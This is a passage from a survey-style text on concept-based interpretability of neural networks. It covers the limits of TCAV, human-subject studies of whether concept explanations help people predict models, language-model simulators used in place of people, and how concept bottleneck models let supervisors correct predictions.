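Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied this kind of overlap with artificial pictures of coloured shapes, so that they could control which properties went together. In one set of pictures, only triangles could be red. They trained a network to recognise striped triangles, and TCAV gave high scores to "striped", "triangle" and "red".

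The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test pictures, so they evidently did not need to be red. The vector for "red" pointed partly towards triangles, so moving the activations along it raised the score. When triangles were no more likely to be red than other shapes, "red" no longer got a high score. Nicolson and colleagues also found that the "red" vector tended to point away from blue and green, so it partly means "not blue and not green".

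The result can also depend on the layer, so an analyst who tests only one may be misled. In a network trained on ImageNet, "striped" had a positive effect on "tiger" in a late layer and no apparent effect in earlier ones, although the vectors could identify striped pictures with more than 96% accuracy in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues measured consistency across layers on a scale from 0, when layers split evenly between positive and negative effects, to 1, when all layers have the same kind of effect. The average for the ImageNet network was 0.87, but 14% of the results scored 0.5 or less, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers differed from the rest.

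Vectors can also depend on position. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the vector represents stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues used this to test whether a network treats both sides of a picture alike, by comparing "left" and "right" vectors.

They also tried the method on a network that detects melanoma. With random photographs as the comparison set, vectors for medical signs such as irregular streaks separated examples of the sign from the comparison photographs with only 50% to 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Comparing against photographs that experts had marked as lacking the sign raised this to between 60% and 75%. Vectors for rulers, dark corners and dark borders reached 80% to 90%. The method was therefore least reliable for the medical signs, which matter most to dermatologists.

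Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors in several layers and checking that the vectors for related concepts have the expected relationships. For instance, the vectors for regular and irregular streaks should point in roughly opposite directions. These checks take little effort and would have exposed some of the problems above, but a vector that passes them may still encode something besides its concept.

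### From correlation to use

TCAV tests causation in a limited sense, since it measures how the output changes when the activations move along a vector. But only a correlation in the probe photographs connects that vector to the word "red". The vector may therefore affect the output even when the named concept does not.

The review by Yeh and colleagues gives an example where the two differ. A model responds only to whether an animal is black or white. Half of the animals are cats, 90% of them white, and half are dogs, 90% of them black. The model answers "white" for 90% of cats and 10% of dogs, so "cat" looks very important, and a vector trained on these pictures may well give the same result.

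The *causal concept effect* compares the model's average output when someone makes the concept present with its average output when someone makes it absent:

E[f(x) | do(c = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(c = 0)].

Here "do" means changing the concept rather than selecting pictures that already have it. Turning a black dog into a black cat doesn't change the model's answer, so the effect of "cat" is 0. Researchers can make such changes exactly in artificial pictures. Real photographs are harder because they require an image generator that changes only the species, and a generator trained on mostly white cats may well lighten the fur too.

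Removing parts of a picture is easier. Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 photographs and deleted the segments belonging to ACE's most important concepts. After they removed five concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. Removing concepts in random order caused fewer errors. This is better evidence that the network uses a concept than a TCAV score is, because the researchers changed the pictures directly.

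Elisha and colleagues use a similar test to weight each concept in an explanation. They blank out the region where the system located the concept and measure how much the probability of the class drops. But blanking out a region also creates artificial edges, which could themselves affect the probability. Elisha and colleagues avoid blanking out the background when they compute their vectors because such edges contaminate the activations.

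Blanking out the flank in the zebra photograph would remove the stripes along with the fur and much of the animal's outline. If the network then stopped classifying the photograph as a zebra, the user would know that it had relied on something on the flank. To find out whether it was the stripes, she would have to paint the flank plain brown without changing its shape.

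## Whether concepts help people predict a model

The fourth premise of the argument for explaining models in concepts is that a user who knows the network relied on the zebra's stripes will be better at predicting its next answer. This may not be true. Researchers have tested it by giving people explanations and asking them questions, and the results conflict, partly because the questions differ.

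### What the experiments ask

Some researchers ask people which explanation they prefer. Others test whether people can recognise a model concept, for example by naming what a group of image patches has in common or by finding the patch that does not belong. Researchers also ask people to predict what the model will output for new instances, or to judge whether it has a bias, such as relying on the background of a photograph.

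Suppose a network tells wolves from huskies only by checking for snow, and 95 of 100 photographs show either a wolf on snow or a husky on grass. An explanation that cites pointed ears would be false, but people would recognise pointed ears at once and might like the explanation. Someone who predicts from the animal alone will still get 95 of the network's 100 answers right. If the network instead weighs the snow against the animal's shape, someone who hears that it uses snow knows about the bias but can't tell what the network will answer for a wolf on grass.

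There is evidence that people prefer explanations based on concepts. For *"Help Me Help the AI"* (2023), Sunnie Kim, Elizabeth Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds, and showed them mock-ups of explanations based on heatmaps, example photographs, concepts and prototypes. The users preferred explanations that referred to parts of the bird, because people explain identifications the same way. They also hoped that explanations would help them take better photographs, learn about birds and judge when to trust the app. Interviews about mock-ups cannot show whether explanations do any of this.

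### The caption study

In an often-cited comparison of concepts and saliency maps, Kim and colleagues trained networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They checked TCAV scores against these networks and asked 50 people online to judge from saliency maps whether a network relied more on the picture or on the caption.

Each person did six tasks about one network. In each task, they saw four images with their saliency maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10, and said how confident they were. People gave the more important of the two a higher rating only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two kinds of saliency map in the experiment led people to the right answer, the other did not.

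Yeh and colleagues also write in their review that people were "almost always able" to give the right answer when they saw TCAV scores instead. The original paper reports no such result. All 50 participants saw saliency maps. The paper compares their ratings with TCAV scores computed by the program, but does not report that any participant saw those scores. Been Kim is an author of both works, so the claim may rest on unpublished data, but the review gives no figures and cites only the original paper.

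The study is therefore evidence that two kinds of saliency map failed to help people answer this question, but it does not show that people did better with concepts. They probably would have done better, but the test would have been too easy, because people could read the answer directly from TCAV scores of 0.9 for the picture and 0.2 for the caption. A fairer test would show people the scores and then ask what the network would call a cucumber captioned "cab".

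### Learning from explanations, then predicting without them

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment closer to this. In a learning phase, people see pictures with a network's answers and an explanation of each answer. In a test phase, they see new pictures without explanations and predict the network's answers. Hiding the explanations matters because an explanation can give away the answer. If a heatmap for "wolf" always covered the whole animal and one for "husky" only its face, people could predict every answer from the heatmaps without learning anything about the network.

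The *utility* of an explanation is

P(correct prediction after learning with explanations) / P(correct prediction after learning without them),

so a utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. People in the comparison group also see pictures with the network's answers, which means that an explanation has to teach them more than they can work out from examples. Nobody sees the true labels, since the task is to predict the network whether or not it is right.

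Colin and colleagues tested six methods that mark important pixels. They recruited 1,150 people for three tasks, each with two possible answers, and analysed data from 30 people per group. In the first task, the network classified huskies and wolves by their background. The second used leaves that non-experts find hard to classify. The third used photographs from ImageNet, half of which the network had misclassified. A control group saw maps of the most eye-catching parts of each picture, made without using the network.

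The table shows accuracy averaged over three rounds of learning and testing. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad are two of the six methods.

| Task | No explanation | Eye-catching parts | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | Utility of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% | 74.0% | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 82.6% | 85.0% | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 56.1% | 53.7% | 55.6% | 0.90 to 1.00 |

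The maps helped people a lot with the wolves and somewhat with the leaves. The smaller gain for leaves is partly due to the formula. People without explanations were already right 75.2% of the time, so even perfect predictions would have a utility of only 1.33, compared with 1.62 for the wolves. On ImageNet, no method improved on having no explanation, although this was the task in which people had to anticipate errors.

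Colin and colleagues also found that none of the standard measures of an explanation's accuracy they tested predicted when a map would help people. Such measures typically involve removing the pixels that a map marks as important and recording how far the network's score falls. A map's usefulness was more closely related to how complicated the map was and how hard it was to tell *what* in the marked region had mattered, such as its shape or colour.

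A concept is meant to supply this information. Thomas Fel, Agustin Picard and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, tested this in 2023 with CRAFT, a method that finds recurring patterns in the activations of image patches and shows people examples of each. On the same benchmark, CRAFT significantly improved results in two of the three scenarios. This is some of the best evidence that concepts help people predict what a network will do, because people had to apply what they had learned to new pictures without seeing an explanation.

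An experiment on bias had a less favourable result. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Leon Sixt, Martin Schuessler and colleagues trained a network on computer-generated pictures of simple animals, so that they knew which attributes it relied on. They asked 240 people to identify those attributes. People who saw only pictures and the network's predictions for them did better than people who saw concept-based explanations. The pictures were artificial, and a different method might have found clearer concepts. Still, the result shows how much people can learn from a well-arranged set of examples, which takes very little effort to produce.

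### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared concepts with examples in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*. They showed 125 people pictures of scenes and asked which of four classes a network had chosen. Some people saw ten example pictures for each class. The others saw 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones present in the picture.

Each concept had a weight for each class. In one explanation of "bedroom", a bed added 4.2 points, a sofa subtracted 1.3 and a cushion added 0.4. As people ticked concepts, a program added up the points for all four classes and displayed the totals.

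| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts present that people recognised | Network's answers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Ten example pictures per class | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the class with the most points, based on the concepts people ticked, was the network's answer, not how often people's own guesses were right. The researchers used only pictures for which correct ticks would give the network's answer, so someone who ticked perfectly would have scored 100%. Mistakes in recognising ordinary things such as sofas and cushions caused all of the missing 35 percentage points. The scores would presumably have been lower still if the researchers had included pictures that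 the explanation got wrong.

The group given 8 concepts scored 4.8 points higher than the group given example pictures, but individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 and 30 points. If each of the four groups had about 31 people, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the study can't establish whether concepts or examples are better. The examples took less time.

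As the list grew, people recognised a much smaller share of the concepts but did not predict the network any worse, probably because many of the concepts on a long list have small weights. Someone who overlooks a bed loses 4.2 points for "bedroom" and may well choose the wrong class, but overlooking a cushion hardly changes the score. Each of these minor concepts still takes time to check.

Ramaswamy and colleagues base their recommended limit of 32 concepts on the fall in recognition and on a second task, in which people chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing how many of the network's answers each one accounted for. In that task, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. The researchers did not test prediction with lists longer than 32, so the limit does not mark a point at which prediction broke down. The participants knew little about machine learning,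 and the researchers point out that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

### Recognising a concept and predicting an answer

Several newer studies test whether people can recognize a concept. Elisha and colleagues showed 58 people photographs with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of example pictures showed the same concept. All five sets came from the same class. People chose correctly 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with a method called MCD, compared with 20% for guessing.

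The study also recorded the share of concepts that people found recognisable, which was 70.5% for ConEx, 62.3% for MCD and 49.5% for ACE. MCD scored much lower than ACE on correct matches but higher on recognisability, although the difference in recognisability was not statistically significant. People can evidently feel that they recognise a concept and still fail to find it in the next picture.

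Neither task involved the network's answers. A participant could match "yellow beak" correctly every time without knowing whether the network would call a toucan a hornbill. In a separate test, Elisha and colleagues found that the highlighted regions did affect the network's output. In 2025, Arne Grobrügge and colleagues introduced HU-MCD, a version of MCD meant to make its concepts easier to understand. They also reported studies of human participants, and they again claimed an improvement in how understandable the concepts were.

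*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both recognition and prediction for a text classifier called ECO-Concept, which learns 20 concepts along with its task. During training, one language model summarises each concept, and another uses the summary to mark matching words in new texts. The closer these marks are to the words that activate the concept, the better the classifier scores, so training favours concepts that are easy to describe.

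Sun and colleagues compared ECO-Concept with three other methods. To measure recognition, they had people look at four texts with highlighted words and pick the one that showed a different concept. To measure prediction, they had 24 people predict a classifier's answers about beer reviews (positive or negative) and news articles (four topics).

| Explanation | Odd one out, beer | Predictions, beer | Odd one out, news | Predictions, news |
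|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 80.8% | not applicable | 70.8% |
| ConceptSHAP | 48.3% | 83.3% | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 50.0% | 95.0% | 75.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 63.3% | 96.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 75.0% | 98.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |

ECO-Concept scored highest on every measure, but neither recognizing concepts nor feeling confident reliably indicated how well people could predict the model's answers. For beer reviews, people found the odd one out about equally often with ConceptSHAP and ProtoTEx, but they correctly predicted 12 percentage points more of the model's answers with ProtoTEx. For news, people correctly predicted more answers with ConceptSHAP than without an explanation, but their average confidence fell from 4.44 to 3.80 out of 5.

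The high prediction scores probably overstate how much people learned about the classifiers. Participants could see the explanation of each answer while they predicted it, and the display showed how much each concept contributed to each class. Someone who saw that most of the contributions favoured "positive" could predict "positive" without reading the review. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding explanations during the test. Participants also always did the round without explanations first, so they had already read the texts when they judged them with explanations.

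The differences between the best methods are also small. Three people judged each of the 20 beer reviews, which makes 60 answers per method, so 98.3% is 59 correct answers and 96.7% is 58. ECO-Concept and Cockatiel therefore differ by one answer.

### Language models in place of people

Each of these studies covers only a few methods and tasks, because every new combination needs new participants. In 2025 Antonin Poché and colleagues proposed a cheaper test called ConSim, in which a language model replaces the human participants. This *simulator* receives a description of the task, some texts with a classifier's answers, and a concept-based explanation of the classifier. It then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, and researchers compare its accuracy with and without the explanation.

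A year later, in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with different classifiers, datasets and simulators. They found broadly the same ranking of methods as before. Sparse autoencoders, for example, again ranked above having no explanation. But they also found that the simulators could do well without using the explanations.

The researchers deliberately chose test texts so that the classifier got half of them wrong, which meant a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% when given only the task description and the class names. To reach 70%, even a simulator that predicted all of the classifier's correct answers would have to match 40% of its errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Presumably some texts mislead both the simulator and the classifier, or have doubtful labels.

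Adding explanations raised the scores only a little, and the quality of the explanation seemed to make little difference. In one test, the classifier sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another used "Scholarship" and "Professor" as a concept that counted against the class. The average score was 71.2% with either method. Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves, but they don't claim that the explanations had no influence. Explicitly telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

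ConSim replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" to prevent this shortcut. A simulator can still recognise a biography as a dentist's, but it must work out from the examples and explanations which label means "dentist". To test this remedy, Poché and colleagues created a useless explanation whose only concept is the name of the predicted class. For example, it explains the prediction "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon". This explanation got the highest score when the class names were hidden, because the simulator could use it to work out what each label meant. A method that finds the concept "teeth" might score well for the same reason, whether or not the classifier uses that concept.

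People take a similar shortcut. Without an explanation, participants in the study by Yang and colleagues mostly assumed that a classifier would label pictures as they would. But a person who has never learned to classify leaves has no answer of her own, whereas a language model can draw on some information about almost any topic in a text. A simulator may therefore need an explanation least when the task is unfamiliar to people, which is when people need one most.

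The size of the measured benefit also depends on the simulator. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) studied the reasons that language models write for their own answers, using both people and language models as simulators. Each simulator saw a yes-or-no question, a model's answer, and an altered version of the question, and predicted the model's answer to the altered version. Reading the model's reasons helped both people and language models. But the weaker of two language models gained about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15, because the stronger one had less room to improve. The reasons were sentences, not concepts, so the study provides evidence about simulators in general. It suggests that a language model simulator may correctly show that an explanation helps, but that the size of the benefit may differ for people.

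### Why the results differ

How useful concepts appear depends largely on what they are compared with. Saliency maps did so badly in the caption study that almost any statement about captions would have beaten them, but example pictures have been much harder to beat. Concepts did worse than sorted examples in the study by Sixt and colleagues, and about as well as examples in the one by Ramaswamy and colleagues. CRAFT is an exception, since the comparison group on that benchmark also learned from pictures and the network's answers. Naming the attributes a network uses may be harder than predicting its answers, because people can develop a good sense of what the network will answer without being able to put it into words.

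Explanations also help mainly when the network is moderately hard to predict. If people can already predict nearly everything it does, an explanation has little to add, and if its errors follow no pattern that people can grasp, an explanation may not help either. The participants found leaves hard to classify, but they could learn how the network classified them. Poché and colleagues found the clearest gains on texts with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance. Sun and colleagues tested prediction only on the two tasks that people had found hardest without explanations, so the benefit would probably have been smaller on the other five.

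People also need to be able to see the concept and think to look for it. Snow is easy to check for once someone learns that it matters, because it fills much of a photograph. In a 2022 study, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation, including concept activation vectors, on networks with planted biases. The explanations were ineffective when users did not know in advance what to look for, especially if the bias was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Müller and Klausing's participants overlooked even identical backgrounds. A concept-based explanation can draw attention to something visible that a person had ignored, but it is less likely to help with a pattern that the person can't see or has no word for.

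Lists of concepts, like rules, trade brevity against accuracy. Some of Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants chose 32 concepts over 16 because the longer list accounted for more of the network's answers, while others thought the small gain in accuracy was not worth the extra concepts. Either choice can be sensible, because one concept can describe a network that responds only to snow, but not one that recognises bedrooms by dozens of weak clues.

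## Supervising a model through concepts

Someone who learns that a network tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background will probably want to correct it. She could relabel its training photographs. If the network computes its answers from named concepts, she could also change the value of one concept and have the network recompute its answer. Either way, she is correcting the model by her own concepts, so it matters whether they stay the same while she works and whether the model's version of each concept is close to hers.

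### When the category changes during labelling

Suppose someone is labelling web pages to train a classifier that finds pages about cats. Pages about pet cats and pages about dogs are easy to label. She then has to decide whether to count a page about lions, a shop that sells cat posters, and a blog whose author sometimes mentions her cat. After a dozen pages about lions, she may decide differently. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this change in her idea of the category *concept evolution*. Her earlier labels still reflect her old idea, and the classifier learns from both the old and new labels.

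To find out how common this is, the researchers had nine machine learning experts label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. The experts gave the same label 81.7% of the time on average, changing about 37 labels each (Amershi, 2016, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*). A classifier that perfectly reproduced the first set of labels would have looked only about 82% accurate when compared with the second.

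Some of these changes could be the wavering over unclear cases that psychologists found in 1978, when students changed their minds about whether bookends are furniture. But people who waver should switch from "yes" to "no" about as often as the reverse. Six of the nine experts made more changes in one direction than in the other, by a statistically significant margin. Their idea of the category had probably shifted, although nine people are too few to show how often this happens.

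The researchers' remedy, *structured labelling*, lets people sort pages into groups within "yes" and "no". The person labelling cat pages can put the lions in one group and the posters in another, and give each group a short description to remind her what she decided. She can merge or split groups, or move a whole group from "yes" to "no" if she changes her mind. An assisted version recommends a group for each new page and shows her similar pages. A patent, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, describes how a program can make such recommendations, for example by comparing how often particular words appear on each page.

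People who used the groups revised their labels significantly more often. Their labels were also more consistent, presumably because many revisions brought old labels into line with the person's current idea of the category. People also preferred the groups to ordinary labelling. Using groups could make labelling slower or faster, because creating and describing them takes time, but moving a group of 30 lion pages corrects 30 labels at once.

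Amershi mentions that developers can also check a classifier's accuracy on each group. In the earlier mole example, this would help reveal the errors on dark skin that the classifier's overall accuracy of 95% hid, but the person labelling the moles would still have to think of making a group for moles on dark skin.

When several people label data, the problem is disagreement. Written guidelines can help, but someone has to foresee the difficult cases. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) instead uses disagreements among online workers to find the ambiguous items, and has the workers group them. Whoever needs the data can then decide how to label each group. One developer could count lions as cats and another could exclude them, without either paying for new labels.

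### A model that answers through named concepts

A label for the whole photograph does not tell a model why the answer is right. In a *concept bottleneck model*, the supervisor can also specify the reasons. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write such a model as

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where x is the photograph, g(x) is a list of predicted concept values, and f computes the answer ŷ from that list. The idea was not new, but earlier versions had lost ground to networks that go straight from pixels to answers. Koh and colleagues showed that developers could turn almost any modern network into a concept bottleneck model. They resize one layer so that it has one number per concept, and train each number to match the labels for its concept.

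This differs from looking for concepts in a finished network because f receives only the concept values. If only "black cap" changes, any change in the answer must come from it. The supervisor can therefore correct a value and see the effect, which Koh and colleagues call an *intervention*.

Suppose a model uses three concepts to tell goldfinches from yellow warblers, and f is linear, so it multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds the results. The model is given a photograph of a goldfinch whose black cap is in shadow.

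| Concept | Predicted value | Weight for goldfinch | Weight for yellow warbler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow breast | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Black cap | 0.2 | 3 | −2 |
| Thin beak | 0.4 | −2 | 2 |

The goldfinch gets 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.7 points and the warbler gets 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.3. If the model converts points to probabilities in the usual way, the probability of a goldfinch is e^0.7 / (e^0.7 + e^1.3), or about 0.35, and the model predicts "yellow warbler".

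A birdwatcher notices the cap and changes its value from 0.2 to 1. The goldfinch's score is now 0.9 + 3 − 0.8 = 3.1 and the warbler's is 0.9 − 2 + 0.8 = −0.3. The probability of a goldfinch rises to 0.97, although she never told the model which species it was. Changing "yellow breast" from 0.9 to 1 would have added 0.1 to both scores and left the probabilities unchanged.

Some corrections evidently help more than others, so people could make those first. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) proposes asking people about concepts that the model predicts with low confidence and that strongly influence its answer. In its experiments on birds, knees and chest X-rays, this rule improved accuracy by 5 to 10% over competing methods after five questions.

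### Three ways to train it

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts.

- In an *independent* model, g learns to predict the concepts from photographs, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two parts first meet when the model is in use.
- In a *sequential* model, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so it can adjust to g's typical mistakes.
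- In a *joint* model, both parts learn together. Training minimises (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts), where λ sets how much the concepts matter. If λ is close to 0, the result is nearly an ordinary network.

They tested these models on two tasks. In the first, the models graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The data contained 36,369 examples, and radiologists had supplied the concept labels. In the second, the models identified 200 species in 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the typical error in the knee grade (root mean square error) and the share of birds the models misidentified.

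| Model | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

These networks date from 2020, so the comparison between them matters more than their absolute accuracy. Training a network to name the concepts did not reduce its accuracy on the knee task, but reduced it somewhat on the bird task. On the knee task, the sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. One likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that radiologists use these concepts to grade knees, whereas no one defines a bird species by 112 attributes.

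Building the concepts into the model also made them easier to read out. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find the bird attributes in an ordinary network's activations, as analysts do to get concept activation vectors. These classifiers got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. With 112 attributes, a 3% error rate still means three or four mistakes per bird for a supervisor to correct.

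Replacing two of the ten predicted knee concepts with their true values reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, the researchers had to correct several groups of attributes before accuracy rose much, partly because they chose the groups at random.

The independent model gained most from corrections. Its second part had learned from true concept values, which is what a correction supplies. The second part of a sequential or joint model has learned from predicted values, so true values can be unlike anything in its training. Koh and colleagues also found that corrections helped less when they replaced the small network that computed the knee grade with a linear formula, although the two versions were about equally accurate before any correction. They could not explain this effect, but it means that a developer who makes the last step linear so that people can read it may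 lose some of the benefit of corrections.

Named concepts can also help keep a model from relying on a shortcut such as the snow. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, so that robins, for example, always appeared against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds. The three bottleneck models got between 48% and 50% of the birds wrong, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary network. The concepts helped because many species share a wing colour, so each colour appeared on many backgrounds and the model was less likely to link the two. The error rate was still high, and the researchers warn that a different set of concepts might give no protection.

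### Concept values that carry extra information

A supervisor who reads "yellow breast: 0.9" will take it to mean that the breast is probably yellow. In a joint or sequential model, the number can also carry information about the answer that is unrelated to whether the breast is yellow, a problem called *leakage*.

Suppose the goldfinch model has only this concept. Both species are yellow, so the concept should be useless for telling them apart. But joint training rewards correct answers as well as correct concepts, so g might learn to give goldfinches 0.90 and warblers 0.98. Both values are close enough to 1 to count as correct. Suppose f then gives the warbler 100 × (c − 0.94) points, where c is the concept value, and the goldfinch 0. The warbler's score is −4 for a typical goldfinch and +4 for a typical warbler, so the model is right every time.

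The explanation "yellow breast" is then true but gives her no information about how the model chose between the species. Correcting a concept can also cause an error. If she sees that a goldfinch's breast is definitely yellow and changes 0.90 to 1, the warbler's score becomes 6, and the model's answer changes from goldfinch to warbler.

Koh and colleagues saw a milder version of this. In a joint model for knees with λ set to 0.01, the concept values matched the true ones less well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error. A year later, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that predicted concepts carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, and that the obvious remedies do not fully remove this extra information.

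One remedy is to round each value to 0 or 1 before f receives it, which removes the difference between 0.90 and 0.98. Independent training also prevents f from learning such differences, because f sees only true labels during training. Both methods can reduce accuracy if the concepts leave out something the answer depends on. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez attribute leakage to these missing concepts, because a model with too few concepts can become more accurate only by encoding extra information in their values. They add a separate path for the missing information and let the prediction of one concept depend on the others. With these changes, models that used only 0 and 1 were about as accurate as models that leaked, and corrections worked much better.

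Koh and colleagues point out that if some information takes a separate route that bypasses the concepts, the supervisor can no longer change one concept in isolation, because that route may carry the same concept. For example, if the route also carries information about the black cap, changing "black cap" in the list corrects only part of what the model uses.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raises a related doubt about whether g uses the right part of the picture. It repeats the knee and bird experiments and uses saliency maps to check which pixels affect each concept. The marked pixels often had no sensible connection with the concept. Saliency maps are imperfect evidence, but the bird labels make the result plausible. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same ones. If most crows in the data were labelled as having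 black wings, every crow got that label, even one whose wings were out of sight. A network can therefore predict "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak.

### Where the concept labels come from

Labelling concepts takes far more work than labelling answers. Each of the 11,788 bird photographs has 28 groups of attributes, so labelling them all takes about 330,000 judgements instead of 11,788. Koh and colleagues argue that the extra labels can be worth collecting in medicine, where a new training example may require an invasive procedure. A doctor who is already reading an X-ray can note a bone spur with little extra effort. This argument is weaker for tasks that have no standard list of concepts and no expert already looking at every picture.

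Many recent systems get both the concepts and their values from other models, so people don't have to label the concepts. *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A language model proposes concepts for each class, such as "a black cap" for goldfinches. A second model, trained on pictures with captions, turns each photograph and each concept into a list of numbers. The similarity between the two lists is the concept's value for that photograph. A final layer then learns to predict the class from these values.

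A picture can have a high similarity score for a concept that isn't visible in it. A photograph of a goldfinch may be close to the phrase "a black cap" because captions often mention the two together, even if the bird has its back to the camera. A model that relies on these scores can still be accurate. Divyansh Srivastava, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng (2024) point out that even randomly chosen concepts can make such a model about as accurate as carefully chosen ones. With enough concepts, the scores preserve most of the network's information about the picture, just as random directions can have a high completeness score. Srivastava, Yan and Weng's system, VLG-CBM, uses an object detector to check that a concept is visible in the picture, and limits how many concepts can contribute to each answer.

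*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found that machine-made concepts differed considerably from experts' labels on some tasks. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat the machine's labels as uncertain. They estimate how reliable each label from a language model is, with a statistical guarantee that does not depend on how the data are distributed, and use these estimates in training. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) instead refines the machine-made concepts with a small number of human labels. This seems more promising for a supervisor, because a statistically reliable label can still be based on a different idea of "black cap" from hers.

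### Supervisors who are unsure or wrong

Suppose the birdwatcher in the example can barely see the cap, rather than being certain about it. If she has to answer yes or no and says no, the value drops from 0.2 to 0, and the model gives the wrong species a higher probability. If she can enter 0.5, the goldfinch gets 1.6 points and the warbler 0.7, so the model predicts goldfinch with a probability of 0.71. Letting people express doubt therefore seems like an easy way to improve the model's predictions.

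In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) tested how uncertain corrections affect concept bottleneck models and a newer variant, the *concept embedding model*, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. In one test, the model added up handwritten digits, and the value of each digit was a concept. The researchers made the corrections artificially uncertain. Models trained only on certain labels gained much less from these corrections, and the benefit shrank sharply as the uncertainty grew. The same happened with chest X-rays. Training on uncertain labels made the models more robust, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

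Real uncertainty is also hard to translate into numbers. The people who labelled the bird photographs had marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues tried different probabilities for "probably" and found that the choice could greatly change the model's accuracy. The alternatives the person had in mind also mattered. Someone who answers "dagger-shaped" for a beak and marks it "probably" may think the beak could be pointed but be sure it isn't rounded. When the researchers spread the doubt over every possible shape, the corrections became much less useful.

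They therefore collected more detailed answers. They asked 89 people online to give probabilities for all 28 groups of attributes in each of two photographs, which produced 4,984 answers. For a wing, a person might give 70% to brown and 30% to grey. People tended to understate small probabilities and overstate large ones, and most often entered 0 or 100. Most were reasonably well calibrated, meaning they were right about as often as their probabilities implied, but a few were far off. Most of the possible colours are obviously absent from any one bird, so people gave many correct zeros, which made them look better calibrated.

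When the researchers used these answers as corrections, some improved the model's prediction and others turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Models trained on uncertain labels did better but still did not perform well.

The study probably somewhat underestimates how well a working supervisor would do. The participants were ordinary internet users, and about half of the photographs were ones the models consistently got wrong. The study also judged answers against the average bird of the species, so an accurate description of an unusual bird would count as wrong. An ornithologist with a clear photograph should do better, but even an expert can't identify features that are hidden, such as a tail behind a branch.

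### Simulated corrections and real ones

Nobody in these experiments corrected a model while it was running. Koh and colleagues simulated corrections with an *oracle*, a program that looks up the true concept value in the stored labels. Collins and colleagues instead collected answers from real people and gave them to the models afterwards.

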